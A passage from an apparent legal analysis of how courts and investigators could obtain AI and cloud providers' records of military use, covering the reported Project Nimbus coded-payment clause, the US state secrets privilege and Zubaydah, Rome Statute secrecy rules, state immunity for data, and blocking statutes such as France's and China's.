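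According to that article, Israeli officials worried that a foreign court might order one of the companies to hand over Israel's data, for example in an investigation of abuses against Palestinians, and forbid it to tell Israel. The contract therefore requires the company to pay Israel "special compensation" within 24 hours of handing over data under a secret order. The payment is a four-digit sum in shekels, made up of the foreign country's telephone code followed by zeros.

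| Country that obtained the data | Telephone code | Payment in shekels |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 1,000 |
| Italy | 39 | 3,900 |
| Ireland | 353 | 3,530 |
| Secrecy order prevents the company from signalling the country | None | 100,000 (about $30,000) |

The Irish figure comes from *Amazon, Google communicate with Israeli gov't through secret code*, an account of the investigation in the Israeli business newspaper Globes. By the same rule, a German order would lead to a payment of 4,900 shekels. The code would not identify the account or the crime. If Ireland obtained the data for the ICC, the payment would indicate Ireland, not the court. Canada and the United States share a dialing prefix, so a payment of 1,000 shekels would not distinguish between them.

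The payment reportedly follows the disclosure, so it would come too late to stop investigators from getting that data. But it could still damage the investigation by alerting officials that a country had secretly obtained military files. They could then delete other records, warn officers not to travel to that country, or pressure witnesses.

Other reported terms would apply earlier. The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025) describes two internal Google reports, one from before the company won the contract and one after. The earlier report states that Google must tell Israel as soon as possible about legal scrutiny abroad and must "Reject, Appeal, and Resist" foreign governments' requests for access. The later one adds that Google must consult the Israeli authorities before responding to law enforcement, and sometimes needs their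 approval. Google staff warned that this could lead the company to violate foreign orders or law.

A company can lawfully resist an order through the courts as long as it obeys the result. If it has promised to appeal every demand, it could therefore delay an investigation by months without breaking any law. But if it has promised to wait for Israel's approval and misses a court's deadline while waiting, it could be in contempt.

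### The denials

Google told the Guardian and its partners that it was "false" to suggest it was involved in illegal activity, and "categorically wrong" to suggest it would evade its legal obligations to the United States or any other country. Amazon said it had a "rigorous global process" for handling lawful orders and no processes for getting around its duty to keep them confidential.

Israel's finance ministry said it was "baseless" to insinuate that Israel compels companies to break the law. In a statement to Globes, it said more than a hundred cloud vendors take part in Nimbus under strict obligations that protect Israel's vital interests. It refused to discuss the terms because they are confidential.

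These statements deny unlawful conduct but do not settle whether the contract contains the payment clause. Neither company answered when asked whether it had ever used the code, and there is no public evidence of such a payment. No government, court or regulator appears to have announced an inquiry into the clause by early December 2026. In April 2026, EFF wrote that Amazon had ignored its letters about Nimbus since late 2024. It said Google had repeatedly promised to answer its questions but had taken no meaningful action.

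### Would a payment break a non-disclosure order?

Lawyers who spoke to the Guardian disagreed about whether the payments could violate the companies' duty to keep an American demand secret. Several, including former US prosecutors, thought they could. A former US government lawyer called the arrangement "awfully cute" and doubted that a court would be sympathetic. Others considered it a "clever" device that might comply with the letter of the law but not its spirit.

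The argument for the companies depends on reading the order narrowly. A payment contains no reference to a warrant, an account or an agency, and a court could have explicitly banned such payments in the order. Some technology companies have used a related device, the "warrant canary", a regularly published statement that the company has received no secret orders, which it stops publishing when one arrives. Defenders of canaries argue that a court can order silence but cannot force a company to publish a falsehood.

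That defence fits the Nimbus payments poorly, because the company would be taking an active step whose meaning both sides had agreed in advance. Section 2705(b) lets a court order a provider not to notify anyone "of the existence" of the demand, and a payment of 1,000 shekels would reveal its existence to Israel. Even the 100,000-shekel payment, which hides the country, would reveal that some country had secretly obtained Israeli data. An American judge would therefore probably treat either payment as a breach of the order, and could punish the company for contempt. Officials wrote in the Israeli documents that their demands "might collide" with US law and that a company might have to choose between breaking the contract and breaking the law.

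The companies' argument looks weaker still in the Netherlands. Article 126bb of the Dutch Code of Criminal Procedure requires a company that receives a demand for stored data to keep everything it knows about the demand secret in the interest of the investigation. A coded payment would disclose some of this information. The EU's e-Evidence Regulation also requires providers to keep European orders confidential, but those orders cannot reach a foreign army's data. In Ireland, the result would depend on which power the police used and what secrecy the law or the judge imposed.

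A prosecutor who knows about such a clause can ask the judge for a more precise order that forbids any payment, code or other signal that could reveal the demand. This would leave little room to argue that such a signal was technically legal. The prosecutor could also ask the company's finance department for sworn confirmation that the company had made no unusual payment to the customer.

### Limits on inspection and suspension

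Standard terms usually give a provider some power to investigate its customers. Anthropic's 2024 terms require customers to answer reasonable questions about their identity and use of the service, and let the company suspend a customer it reasonably believes is breaking its usage policy. If the company questioned the intelligence unit about its ranking of townspeople, the unit's answers would become evidence in the company's files.

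The reported Nimbus terms leave much less room for this. According to The Wire, Israel may put any data on the two clouds and use any service, as long as it does not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology. The companies may not suspend or restrict service even if Israel breaches their usual terms, and would face financial penalties if they did. Engadget's *Google and Amazon's Israeli cloud contracts* notes that Microsoft reportedly lost the Nimbus bid partly because it refused some of Israel's terms. Microsoft later suspended some services to an Israeli military unit under a separate contract.

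Google says that its terms of service and acceptable use policy apply to Nimbus, and that Nimbus is not directed at highly sensitive, classified or military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. The Intercept reports that an Israeli finance ministry spokesperson confirmed that amended, confidential terms of use exist. It also reports that Google, in internal reports, expected unclassified work from the defence ministry and the Shin Bet security service under Nimbus, and a separate contract for classified work.

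A ban on inspection can prevent some evidence from being created. Google's internal report predicted "very limited visibility" into Israel's use of its services. It also described a team of Israeli employees with security clearance who would receive information they could not share with the rest of the company. A US court could order Google to produce what it controls, but managers in California might not know what to search for.

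Amazon similarly says it has no "visibility" into what customers run on its cloud. It repeated this in November 2026 in response to a Guardian investigation summarised in The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims*. Leaked documents cited in the article indicate that an Israeli military department told Amazon in early 2024 about its upload of photographs for facial recognition. The Israeli military said it does not comment on contracts or services related to operational needs. If the department did send Amazon such a message, Amazon could have it in its own records even if it never opened the photographs.

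Agreeing not to monitor how a customer uses its services may also increase a provider's legal risk. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told The Intercept that an important question for a court would be whether Google knew or should have known that its software was being used to commit atrocities. Before Google signed the contract, its first internal report warned that its services could be linked to human rights violations, including in the West Bank. The report is Google's own business record, so a US prosecutor or civil litigant could seek it from Google without asking for any of Israel's files, although Google might claim legal privilege over advice from its lawyers.

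## State secrecy and state immunity

Contracts cannot block a valid order for records, but a government sometimes can by claiming that disclosure would harm national security. Most secrecy rules protect only the secrets of the government that invokes them. A foreign army that rents an AI model from an American company cannot itself claim the US state secrets privilege, and Ireland or the Netherlands would struggle to argue that the army's files concern their own security. The army's government can instead claim state immunity, the rule that one state's courts may not exercise certain powers over another state or its property. No international court has decided whether immunity covers data on a private company's servers.

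| Rule | Whose secrets or property it protects | Who can invoke it |
|---|---|---|
| US state secrets privilege | The United States | The US government |
| Security refusal in mutual legal assistance | The state asked for help | That state |
| Rome Statute, Article 93(4) | The member state asked for help | That state |
| Rome Statute, Article 72(4) | Any state whose information the court may disclose | That state |
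| Rome Statute, Article 73 | A state or organisation that gave another state a document in confidence | The state asked for help, if the source refuses consent |
| State immunity, and Rome Statute, Article 98(1) | A foreign state | Usually the foreign state; Article 98(1) also binds the court |

### The US state secrets privilege

In 1948 a B-29 bomber carrying secret electronic equipment crashed in Georgia. The widows of three civilians who died sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court allowed the Air Force to withhold the report without any judge reading it. The Air Force later declassified the report, and the daughter of one victim obtained a copy in 2000. It described maintenance failures and contained little or nothing about the secret equipment.

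The U.S. Supreme Court restated the *Reynolds* test in *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022):

1. The head of the department that controls the information must consider the matter personally and make a formal claim.
2. The judge decides whether there is a reasonable danger that disclosure would harm national security.
3. The more the other side needs the evidence, the more closely the judge should examine the claim.
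4. If the judge is satisfied that military secrets are at stake, the privilege prevails however great the need.

Only the government can claim or waive the state secrets privilege, as the Congressional Research Service's *Abu Zubaydah and the State Secrets Doctrine* (2022) explains. The government can join a lawsuit between other parties to claim it. An AI company that wants to use the privilege to hide its work for the Pentagon therefore needs the Pentagon to claim it.

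The state secrets privilege applies in civil cases. In American criminal trials, the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 lets judges approve summaries in place of classified documents. If the government still withholds something the defence needs, the judge can dismiss the charges.

### The Zubaydah case

Pakistani officials working with the CIA captured Abu Zubaydah in March 2002. The CIA believed he was a senior al-Qaeda figure, and its interrogators subjected him to waterboarding and other treatment that the US government has since called torture. He says the agency held him in Poland from late 2002 to 2003. The European Court of Human Rights agreed in 2014 that it had, but the CIA has never confirmed holding him there.

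Polish prosecutors had been investigating the alleged prison since 2008, and Zubaydah's lawyers filed a criminal complaint with them in 2010. They asked the United States for information under a mutual legal assistance treaty, but the Justice Department refused on national security grounds. The prosecutors closed the case, reopened it after the European court's ruling, asked again and were refused again. They then invited Zubaydah's lawyers to submit evidence. The lawyers used section 1782, the law on gathering American evidence for foreign cases, to seek documents and testimony from James Mitchell and John Jessen, two former CIA contractors who had designed the interrogation programme.

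An appeals court would have allowed some of this, reasoning that the prison's location was already public and that private contractors could not confirm anything on the government's behalf. The Supreme Court disagreed, and six of the nine justices voted to dismiss the application. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote for the majority that 12 of the 13 document requests mentioned Poland, so almost any answer would confirm or deny that the prison was there. He reasoned that an insider's confirmation would remove nearly all the doubt left by press reports and could make foreign intelligence services less willing to trust the CIA. He treated the contractors' answers as the CIA's own because they had worked directly for the agency and played a central role. He also thought Zubaydah had little need to prove the location, since his lawyer mainly wanted to know what had happened inside the cell.

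In separate opinions, other U.S. Supreme Court justices disagreed about a judge's role. Justice Brett Kavanaugh described the privilege as "absolute, not qualified" and the government's initial burden as light. Justice Elena Kagan accepted that the location was secret but would have let the trial judge separate it from evidence about Zubaydah's treatment. Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, saw no secret left to protect. The CIA had conceded that its techniques and the conditions of confinement were no longer classified. Mitchell had published a book with the agency's permission, and he and Jessen had testified in other cases using code names for the prisons. Gorsuch concluded that the government's real aim was to obstruct the Polish investigation and avoid embarrassment.

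The earlier testimony makes Gorsuch's argument hard to rebut, at least for the evidence about how Zubaydah was treated. The majority relied heavily on how the lawyers had worded their requests, and four justices suggested that Zubaydah could file a new application that did not refer to Poland.

### What the ruling means for AI contractors

In a variation on the invented example, an American intelligence agency, rather than the army, uses a hosted model to choose the schoolteacher as a target. If his relatives sought the provider's logs under section 1782, the government could join the case and claim the privilege. Engineers with security clearances who ran the system for the agency would resemble Mitchell and Jessen, so their answers could count as official confirmation even if newspapers had already described the system. An engineer would resemble them much less if the company had sold the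 agency an ordinary subscription and knew nothing about the target.

The relatives should therefore avoid requests that require the company to confirm a secret programme or a foreign partner. A request for "all records of the joint targeting programme with Country X" would probably fail. A request for the model's known error rates in translating a particular dialect might succeed, because the company could answer it without revealing who used the model.

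A foreign army cannot claim the US state secrets privilege, but the US government might claim it for the army's benefit. In *Zubaydah*, the harm at issue was to relations with foreign intelligence services. If the army shares intelligence with the United States, the CIA could argue that releasing the army's prompts would cause the same kind of harm. This argument would be weaker if the army had bought the AI service commercially and no US agency had been involved.

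### Demands for records of classified AI use

The US military now uses many commercial models on secret networks. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). On 1 May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight companies for classified systems. In a letter to the defence secretary that July, Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, complained that the department had released almost no details of the contracts beyond permission for all "lawful operational use".

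No court, legislature or inspector general appears to have publicly demanded the logs of a classified AI system in 2025 or 2026. Several people have asked related questions:

- In February 2026, a letter published by Senator Ossoff's office (2026) asked whether X or any third party would have access to the department's prompts, outputs and logs.
- In March, lawmakers asked whether AI had identified a school in Minab, Iran, as a target before a strike on 28 February, and whether a person had checked the target (NBC News).
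- In July, Warren asked for the full contracts, which AI tools help select targets, and how the department checks their accuracy. She also wrote to the heads of seven of the companies, according to MeriTalk.
- In September, the news organisation The War Horse sued the department over its refusal to disclose how senior military officials use generative AI (Democracy Defenders Fund's *DDF Sues Department of Defense Over Failure to Disclose Senior Leadership’s Records* (2026)).

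The lawsuit comes closest to a demand for usage records, but it concerns officials' use of AI in general. The lawmakers ask for explanations and contracts in their letters, but letters from individual members of Congress are not subpoenas. The House Armed Services Committee could issue a subpoena. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* reports that the committee's leaders lacked a clear understanding of how the military was using AI in the war with Iran. "I'm not looking for detail like that," its chairman, Mike Rogers, said.

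A judge can sometimes examine secret records privately. On 30 September 2026, a federal judge in New York ordered the government to give him a legal memo justifying military strikes on boats, so that he could decide whether to release it. The ACLU's *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale* (2026) calls the strikes murder and says they have killed 234 people. The administration has defended them as lawful attacks on drug traffickers. The case does not involve AI, but a judge could use the same procedure for prompts that an agency refused to release under freedom of information law.

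Providers may also create evidence when they question a military customer. Any written inquiry would be a provider business record, though the government could still claim that its contents were secret. Reports indicate that the US military used Anthropic's model Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and Anthropic then reportedly asked the Pentagon about that use. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), officials became concerned that the company might try to restrict them, and reportedly asked AI companies to permit "all lawful purposes". In the dispute that followed, a judge ruled in August that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism (Associated Press, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). Other companies may now be reluctant to question military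 customers.

### When a state refuses to help another state

Treaties on mutual legal assistance usually let a state refuse a request that would harm its sovereignty, security or other essential interests. The 1959 European convention on mutual assistance refers to the essential interests "of its country", meaning the country that receives the request. The Budapest Convention on cybercrime has a similar rule.

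If Germany asks Ireland for the army's prompts, these words do not clearly cover the secrets of the army's own state. Releasing a foreign target list would not normally endanger Ireland. But "other essential interests" is vague, so Irish ministers who wanted to protect an ally could argue that disclosure would harm Ireland itself, by damaging diplomatic relations or stopping a friendly government from sharing warnings about terrorism.

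The ICJ set some limits on such refusals in 2008, in a case between Djibouti and France. Djibouti had asked France for its file on the death of Bernard Borrel, a French judge whose body was found in Djibouti in 1995. France refused because the file contained intelligence documents, even though it had declassified them for its own investigation. The court held that a state has wide discretion to refuse on security grounds but must use it in good faith. It accepted France's reasons but found that France had broken the treaty by not explaining them to Djibouti. It did not order France to hand over the file. A German prosecutor could insist on an explanation from Ireland but might get nothing more.

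### Secrecy under the Rome Statute

Under Article 93(4) of the Rome Statute, a member state can refuse an ICC request on security grounds only if the evidence "relates to its national security", not another state's. The national security provisions of Australia's law on the ICC likewise refer to Australia's own interests.

Under Article 72 of the Rome Statute, a state that objects to disclosure must first try to reach a compromise with the prosecutor, the defence or the judges. The court might narrow its request, find another source, accept a summary or hold a closed hearing. If no compromise works, the state must give its reasons, unless the reasons would themselves reveal a secret. The judges' options then depend on who has objected, but in every case they must first find that the evidence is relevant and necessary to decide guilt or innocence.

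| Objection | What the judges can do |
|---|---|
| Ireland refuses a request in order to protect its own security | Consult Ireland again, make a finding of non-compliance, or draw an inference at trial |
| The army's state intervenes to protect its information, and Ireland has not refused | Order disclosure, or draw an inference at trial |

The second row follows from Article 72(4), which lets a state intervene when it learns that someone is likely to disclose its information. *Art.72 Protection of national security information*, a legal commentary, describes this as a way to stop disclosure by a third party, which could include an AI provider. The article refers to "a State", not only to member states, so an army's government could probably use it without joining the court. Intervening would entitle that government to be heard, but not to block the disclosure on its own authority. Ireland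 might still try to avoid the second row by arguing that the army's secrets affect Irish security too.

Inferences are a limited substitute for documents. If a government hid the logs, judges would hesitate to convict an officer on that basis, since he may have had no say in the decision to hide them. They could more fairly draw an inference in his favour if the missing logs might have shown that he rejected the model's ranking.

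Article 73 deals with documents that one state has given another in confidence. The receiving state must ask the source state for consent to disclose them. If the source state is not a member of the court and refuses, the receiving state tells the court it cannot provide the documents. Article 73 would cover a target list the army had shared with Dutch intelligence, but it does not clearly cover files the army uploaded to a company, because the army never gave those to the Dutch state.

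Article 98(1) of the Rome Statute bars the ICC from pursuing a request that would make a member state violate the immunity of another state's property, unless the other state waives that immunity. It could block a request to the Netherlands for the army's recordings if they are immune property. Article 98(2) covers agreements about surrendering people, so it would not protect data. In 2019 the ICC's appeals judges rejected Jordan's argument that immunity had prevented it from arresting Omar al-Bashir while he was Sudan's president, but that ruling concerned a head of state and left unclear how immunity applies to property.

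### The Blaškić ruling

The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) was much less willing to accept claims of state secrecy. Tihomir Blaškić commanded Bosnian Croat forces that prosecutors accused of crimes against Muslim civilians. In January 1997, the tribunal ordered Croatia and its defence minister, Gojko Šušak, to produce military documents for his case. Croatia replied that only it could judge what its security required.

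The appeals judges rejected that argument in October 1997. They noted that the tribunal's statute obliged states to comply with its orders and made no exception for security. They also reasoned that military documents are often the best evidence of what a commander knew and controlled, so a right to withhold them could make trials impossible. The same reasoning applies to an AI log showing what an officer read before a strike.

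The judges did offer states some protection. A single judge could read the documents in private, with no transcript, and return anything irrelevant or too sensitive. The state could supply its own translations so that tribunal staff never saw the papers, and could black out passages if a senior official explained why. In rare cases, when a document was extremely sensitive but barely relevant, a minister could submit a sworn statement instead of handing it over.

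Croatia still won part of the case. The judges cancelled the subpoena because the tribunal could not issue one to a state or to an official acting in an official capacity. The tribunal could, however, issue a binding order to Croatia itself and subpoena private individuals.

The ICC has less power over secret documents than the Yugoslavia tribunal had. The UN Security Council created the tribunal under its power to bind all UN members, while states negotiated the ICC's Rome Statute and wrote in protections for themselves. *International Criminal Tribunals and State Sources of Proof* (2004) suggests that *Blaškić* may challenge these more protective provisions. The ruling could influence how ICC judges examine a security claim, but they cannot use it to remove an exception from the treaty.

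Blaškić's case shows why defendants may also need secret records. The tribunal sentenced him to 45 years in prison in 2000. In 2004 its appeals judges overturned most of the convictions and cut the sentence to nine years, relying partly on new evidence, some of it from Croatian archives that opened only after President Franjo Tuđman died.

### Is an army's data immune state property?

The main treaty on state immunity, the UN convention of 2004, protects military property from measures "such as attachment, arrest or execution". In 2025 it still had fewer than the 30 ratifications it needs to enter into force, though courts treat parts of it as customary law. When the UN General Assembly adopted it, members agreed that it did not cover criminal proceedings. The convention therefore helps an army more against a civil claim than against a war crimes warrant, where its government would have to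 rely on customary law.

The closest ICJ case arose in December 2013, when Australian intelligence agents searched the Canberra office of the lawyer Bernard Collaery and took papers and electronic data. Collaery was advising Timor-Leste in a dispute with Australia over an oil and gas treaty. Timor-Leste argued that the material was its property and that international law made it inviolable. In March 2014 the ICJ ordered Australia to keep the material sealed and not to use it against Timor-Leste.

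The ICJ's order in Timor-Leste's case against Australia gives only modest support to a government claiming immunity for its army's targeting prompts. The order protected electronic data in a private office on another state's territory, but it was temporary, and the court based it on Timor-Leste's plausible right to consult its lawyers without interference. Targeting prompts have little in common with legal advice. The court did not decide whether all state data is immune. Australia returned the material in 2015, and the case ended without a final judgment.

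Some governments have negotiated explicit protection for data they store abroad. Under a 2017 agreement, Estonia keeps copies of important state databases in a data centre in Luxembourg, an arrangement known as a data embassy. Luxembourg's authorities may not enter Estonia's space without Estonia's consent, and the data is immune from search and seizure. Supporters of broad immunity can argue that the agreement confirms what international law already requires, while critics can answer that Estonia would not have needed it if ordinary cloud storage were immune.

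For an army with no such agreement, the strength of the claim probably depends on what investigators do. If Dutch police seized a server the army owned, they would be taking military property. If they ordered a provider to copy files from its own machines, the army would keep its files, and the order would bind only the company. The army could object that this distinction makes little sense for data, because a copy reveals the secret as fully as the original. A judge might find that persuasive for prompts and recordings, but invoices and staff emails belong to the provider.

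### Orders for a foreign state's data in US courts

American law gives a foreign army little basis for claiming that its data is immune when a disclosure order goes to a private provider. The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 protects a foreign state from many lawsuits and shields its military property from attachment and execution. In *Republic of Argentina v. NML Capital* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the Act did not stop a creditor from demanding information about Argentina's assets from two banks, because it contained no general immunity from disclosure. Argentina could still object on grounds of privilege or respect for foreign governments.

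The Act offers even less protection in criminal cases. In *Halkbank v. United States* (2023), the Supreme Court held that it does not give immunity from criminal prosecution, but left open whether older common law does. In an earlier case, a federal court fined an unnamed company owned by a foreign government $50,000 a day for defying a grand jury subpoena. An American provider with no foreign state owner has a weaker claim to immunity than either company. The army could ask the court to hear its objections if it learned of the warrant, and diplomatic concerns might persuade the Justice Department not to seek one. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations separately protects embassy archives, but not an army's ordinary cloud account.

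### The seizure of NSO's documents

A government can also stop disclosure by taking control of the records before a foreign court obtains them. In October 2019 WhatsApp sued NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus spyware, in California over the alleged hacking of 1,400 users. NSO contested the claims and argued that it shared its government customers' immunity. American courts rejected the immunity argument, and the Supreme Court declined to hear NSO's appeal in January 2023.

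By then, Israel had reportedly acted to protect NSO's files. *Israel Maneuvered to Prevent Disclosure of State Secrets* (Rueckert and Pfenniger, 2024) reports that in July 2020 a Tel Aviv judge approved the government's request to seize documents from NSO's offices. The government feared that disclosure in the lawsuit would seriously harm Israel's security and foreign relations. Lawfare reports that the order also barred NSO from giving documents or technical materials to "any external person or entity" without Israeli permission. A separate gag order kept the seizure out of the Israeli press.

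The account draws partly on files that hackers said they had taken from Israel's justice ministry. Amnesty International's technical team could not verify the leaked emails cryptographically, but found no obvious tampering in other files. It also found signs that the hackers were in Iran's time zone. The reporters confirmed their main findings through other sources and an additional official document. The ministry denied that it had acted to harm or obstruct the lawsuit. NSO said that, as a law-abiding company, it could not comment.

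NSO lost the case despite the seizure. In February 2024 the American judge ordered NSO to produce the relevant spyware, though not its customer list. In July WhatsApp said it had still received no documents about the spyware. Soon after the seizure became public, the judge refused WhatsApp's request for more Israeli witnesses and documents, according to The Record's *Judge says maker of Pegasus spyware does not need to provide sought-after*. But in December she penalised NSO for failing to produce its source code properly and ruled that it had broken US hacking laws. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *NSO Group lawsuit re hacking WhatsApp users* reports that she also strictly limited the evidence NSO could present at the trial on damages.

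An army's government could use the same method against an AI provider's local office, with police seizing its contracts and forbidding its staff to send anything abroad. The government might have time to do this if the provider warned its customer about a foreign demand. An American provider would be harder to control than NSO, whose headquarters and files were in Israel, because police could not seize copies that the parent company already held in the United States.

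## Data localization and blocking statutes

Israel kept NSO's documents in the country by seizing them, but many states have permanent laws that apply to every company. Localization laws determine where a company must store data. Blocking statutes forbid handing data to foreign authorities except through approved channels. A newer European rule requires cloud providers to resist some foreign demands. A judge in another country can still order disclosure after weighing these laws. In 2025 a Canadian judge ordered the French cloud company OVHcloud to produce customer records, although the French government had warned that sending them would be illegal.

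| Rule | What it requires | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Localization: Russia's Personal Data Law, Article 18(5) | Companies that collect Russian citizens' personal data must record and store it in databases in Russia | 1 to 6 million roubles, or up to 18 million for a repeat offence |
| Blocking: China's Data Security Law, Article 36 | Nobody in China may give data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement without official approval | Up to 1 million yuan, or up to 5 million and loss of licences in serious cases |
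| Blocking: France's Law 68-678, Article 1 bis | Nobody may seek or supply economic, commercial, industrial, financial or technical information as evidence for foreign proceedings, unless a treaty or other law allows it | Six months in prison and €18,000, or €90,000 for a company |
| Blocking: EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 48 | A foreign order for personal data is enforceable only under an international agreement, though other grounds for a transfer may apply | Up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
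| Resistance: EU Data Act, Article 32 | Cloud providers must prevent foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data held in the EU if this would conflict with EU or national law | Set by each member state |

### Localization laws

Russia's data localization rule took effect in September 2015. In 2016 Russia blocked LinkedIn for breaking it, a much heavier penalty than a fine. Since July 2025 the rule has forbidden companies to use foreign databases when they first collect the data it covers, though they may still send a copy abroad afterwards.

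A localization law does not by itself forbid disclosure. If a provider keeps one copy of an account in Moscow and another in Dublin, Irish police can still obtain the Dublin copy, but Russian authorities can seize the Moscow copy. A 2016 Russian law also requires messaging services to store users' messages for up to six months and give them to the security services on demand. A government accused of atrocities could use such powers to read what witnesses have written.

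Local storage can also help investigators, because the local state can seize data held on its territory. Guidelines that Nigeria's information technology agency first issued in 2013 require companies to host government data in the country unless they get permission to store it elsewhere. Nigeria is an ICC member, so it could obtain files from a local data centre and pass them to the court's Office of the Prosecutor, as Wilmshurst and colleagues say member states can. If the files were only in the United States, Nigeria would face the American restrictions on helping the court.

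Whether this route works depends on who is under suspicion. In December 2020 the ICC's prosecutor found a reasonable basis to believe that both the armed group Boko Haram and Nigeria's security forces had committed war crimes and crimes against humanity. The Nigerian military told her that it had examined the allegations against its troops and dismissed them. Nigerian police would have good reason to seize a server holding a Boko Haram commander's prompts. But if the prosecutor's office wanted the army's prompts, it would have to ask the government whose soldiers were accused, and that government could refuse on national security grounds.

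### What blocking statutes forbid

Two overlapping Chinese laws restrict the transfer of evidence to foreign authorities. Article 36 of the Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, applies to data stored in China. A 2018 law on international criminal assistance forbids people and organisations in China to give foreign countries evidence or help without official consent, wherever the data is stored, though it specifies no penalty. A Chinese AI company might therefore avoid Article 36 by storing an army's prompts in Singapore, but its engineers in Beijing could still break the 2018 law by sending those prompts to a German prosecutor.

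The French statute allows disclosure under a treaty. A company that receives a foreign demand must report it to the economy ministry, whose economic security office, known as SISSE, gives an opinion on whether the law applies. The statute would clearly cover an invoice for processor time, but it is less clear that it covers an officer's question to an AI system about a schoolteacher, which is hardly "economic" or "technical" information. Enforcement has been rare. In the best-known case, France's highest court upheld a €10,000 fine against a lawyer in 2007.

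Article 48 of the GDPR could apply to the invented example, because the regulation covers a provider's EU subsidiary even if its customer is a foreign army. Suppose the FBI serves a warrant on the American parent for the recordings in the Dutch data centre. The warrant is based on American law, not a treaty, so the Irish subsidiary could not treat it as enforceable in the EU. The subsidiary would need a legal basis for disclosing the recordings and a separate ground for sending them abroad, such as an important public interest that EU or national law recognises. A request to the Netherlands for mutual legal assistance would satisfy Article 48. The article deals with orders from non-EU countries, so it would not block an Irish court from ordering the subsidiary to produce records for the ICC.

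### The European duty to resist

The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud providers to take "all adequate technical, organisational and legal measures, including contracts". It covers only non-personal data, such as the total hours of audio the unit processed. Where no treaty applies, a provider may comply with a foreign order only if the foreign legal system meets three conditions:

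- It requires the order to give reasons, be proportionate and be specific, for instance by naming a suspect.
- It lets a court review the provider's objections.
- It lets that court take account of interests that EU law protects.

A US warrant for one account would probably meet the EU Data Act's conditions for disclosure. The provider must disclose as little as the order permits and notify the customer first. If the customer is an army under criminal investigation, the provider can delay the notice for as long as the investigation requires secrecy.

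These protections also matter to people who are not accused of anything. Raab-Gray's *Cloud and Government Access* discusses aid organisations that talk to all sides in a war, including groups that some governments call terrorists. If a government asks an aid organisation for records of those talks, the organisation can object and may be able to claim immunity. If the government asks the cloud provider instead, the organisation depends on the provider to object and, where the law allows, to tell it about the demand.

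### How courts handle conflicting laws

To compare the tests, suppose again that a militia, not an army, used the AI model to choose the schoolteacher's house. The provider stores the prompts in the militia's home state, which has a blocking statute like China's. One victim was American, so the FBI has obtained a warrant against the provider's American parent. A German judge has sent the Irish subsidiary a European production order for the same prompts. Both companies can retrieve them, but the provider's staff in the home state could be punished if either company does.

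The CLOUD Act lets a provider ask a US court to cancel or change a demand. To do so, according to the Congressional Research Service, the provider must reasonably believe that the target is not a US person and lives outside the United States, and that disclosure would create a material risk of breaking foreign law. The foreign country must also have a CLOUD Act agreement, so the provision does not cover conflicts with the laws of the home state, France, Ireland or the Netherlands.

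If the challenge were available, the provider would have 14 days to file it. The judge would then weigh eight factors, including the interests of both governments, the likely penalties abroad, the target's ties to the United States and whether investigators could get the evidence another way.

For countries without an agreement, the Act preserves comity, an older doctrine under which courts show respect for foreign laws. In the leading case, *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale* (1987), people injured in a plane crash in Iowa sued two French aircraft makers, which argued that the French blocking statute prevented them from producing documents. The Supreme Court held that American courts could still order production despite the statute, and pointed to the first five factors below. Many lower courts add the last two.

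| Factor | How it applies to the militia's prompts |
|---|---|
| Importance of the evidence | Great, if no other record shows why the militia chose the house |
| How specific the request is | Favours the FBI if it asks for one account over a few weeks |
| Whether the information originated in the United States | It did not, which favours the provider |
| Other ways to obtain it | A request to the home state, which might protect the militia |
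| The interests of both countries | The US interest in prosecuting an American's killing, against the home state's interest in controlling evidence on its territory |
| Hardship for the provider | Fines, or prison for its local staff |
| Good faith | Better if the provider has asked the home state for permission |

An American judge would probably order disclosure, especially if the home country had a record of ignoring requests for legal assistance. In 2019 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld fines of $50,000 a day against three Chinese banks that refused to produce records about alleged North Korean sanctions evasion. The banks argued that Chinese law required the United States to request the records through mutual legal assistance, but the judges accepted that such requests had usually failed. That case involved subpoenas. The weight a judge must give foreign law is less settled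 when investigators use a warrant to seek prompts.

Under the e-Evidence Regulation, the Irish subsidiary would have 10 days to send the German authorities an objection explaining the home state's law and how it applies. The objection could not rely only on the data being stored outside the EU. To keep the order, the authorities would have to refer it to a German court, and the subsidiary would not have to produce the prompts in the meantime.

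The court would first decide whether the home state's law applied to the prompts and prohibited their disclosure. If it did, the court would weigh the interests behind that law, including national security, against the seriousness of the crime and Germany's need for the evidence. It would also consider where the crime took place, where the victims lived, what ties the provider had to the home state, and what penalties the provider's staff might face.

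The German court would have a harder decision than the American one. The seriousness of the killings would favor upholding the order, but the crime and nearly all the victims have much closer ties to the home state than to Germany. The court might still uphold the order if the home state was shielding the militia, because that state's interest in secrecy would then deserve less weight. Neither ruling would protect the provider's staff in the home state from prosecution there, so it would be safer for employees elsewhere to retrieve the prompts.

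### The Canadian order against OVHcloud

On 19 April 2024 the Royal Canadian Mounted Police obtained a production order against OVHcloud's French parent company and its Canadian subsidiary. The order required subscriber and account data, but not content, linked to four network addresses on servers in France, Britain and Australia. *What digital sovereignty?* (2025), a blog post by a lawyer who advises companies on Canadian police demands, says the order came from a national security investigation.

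The subsidiary replied that only the parent held the data. The parent replied that it did not operate in Canada and that the French blocking statute prohibited disclosure. SISSE agreed, writing in May 2024 and January 2025 that sending the data directly to the police would be illegal, according to heise online's *Canadian Court*. France's justice ministry then promised to process a formal request quickly, and OVHcloud preserved the data so it would be ready.

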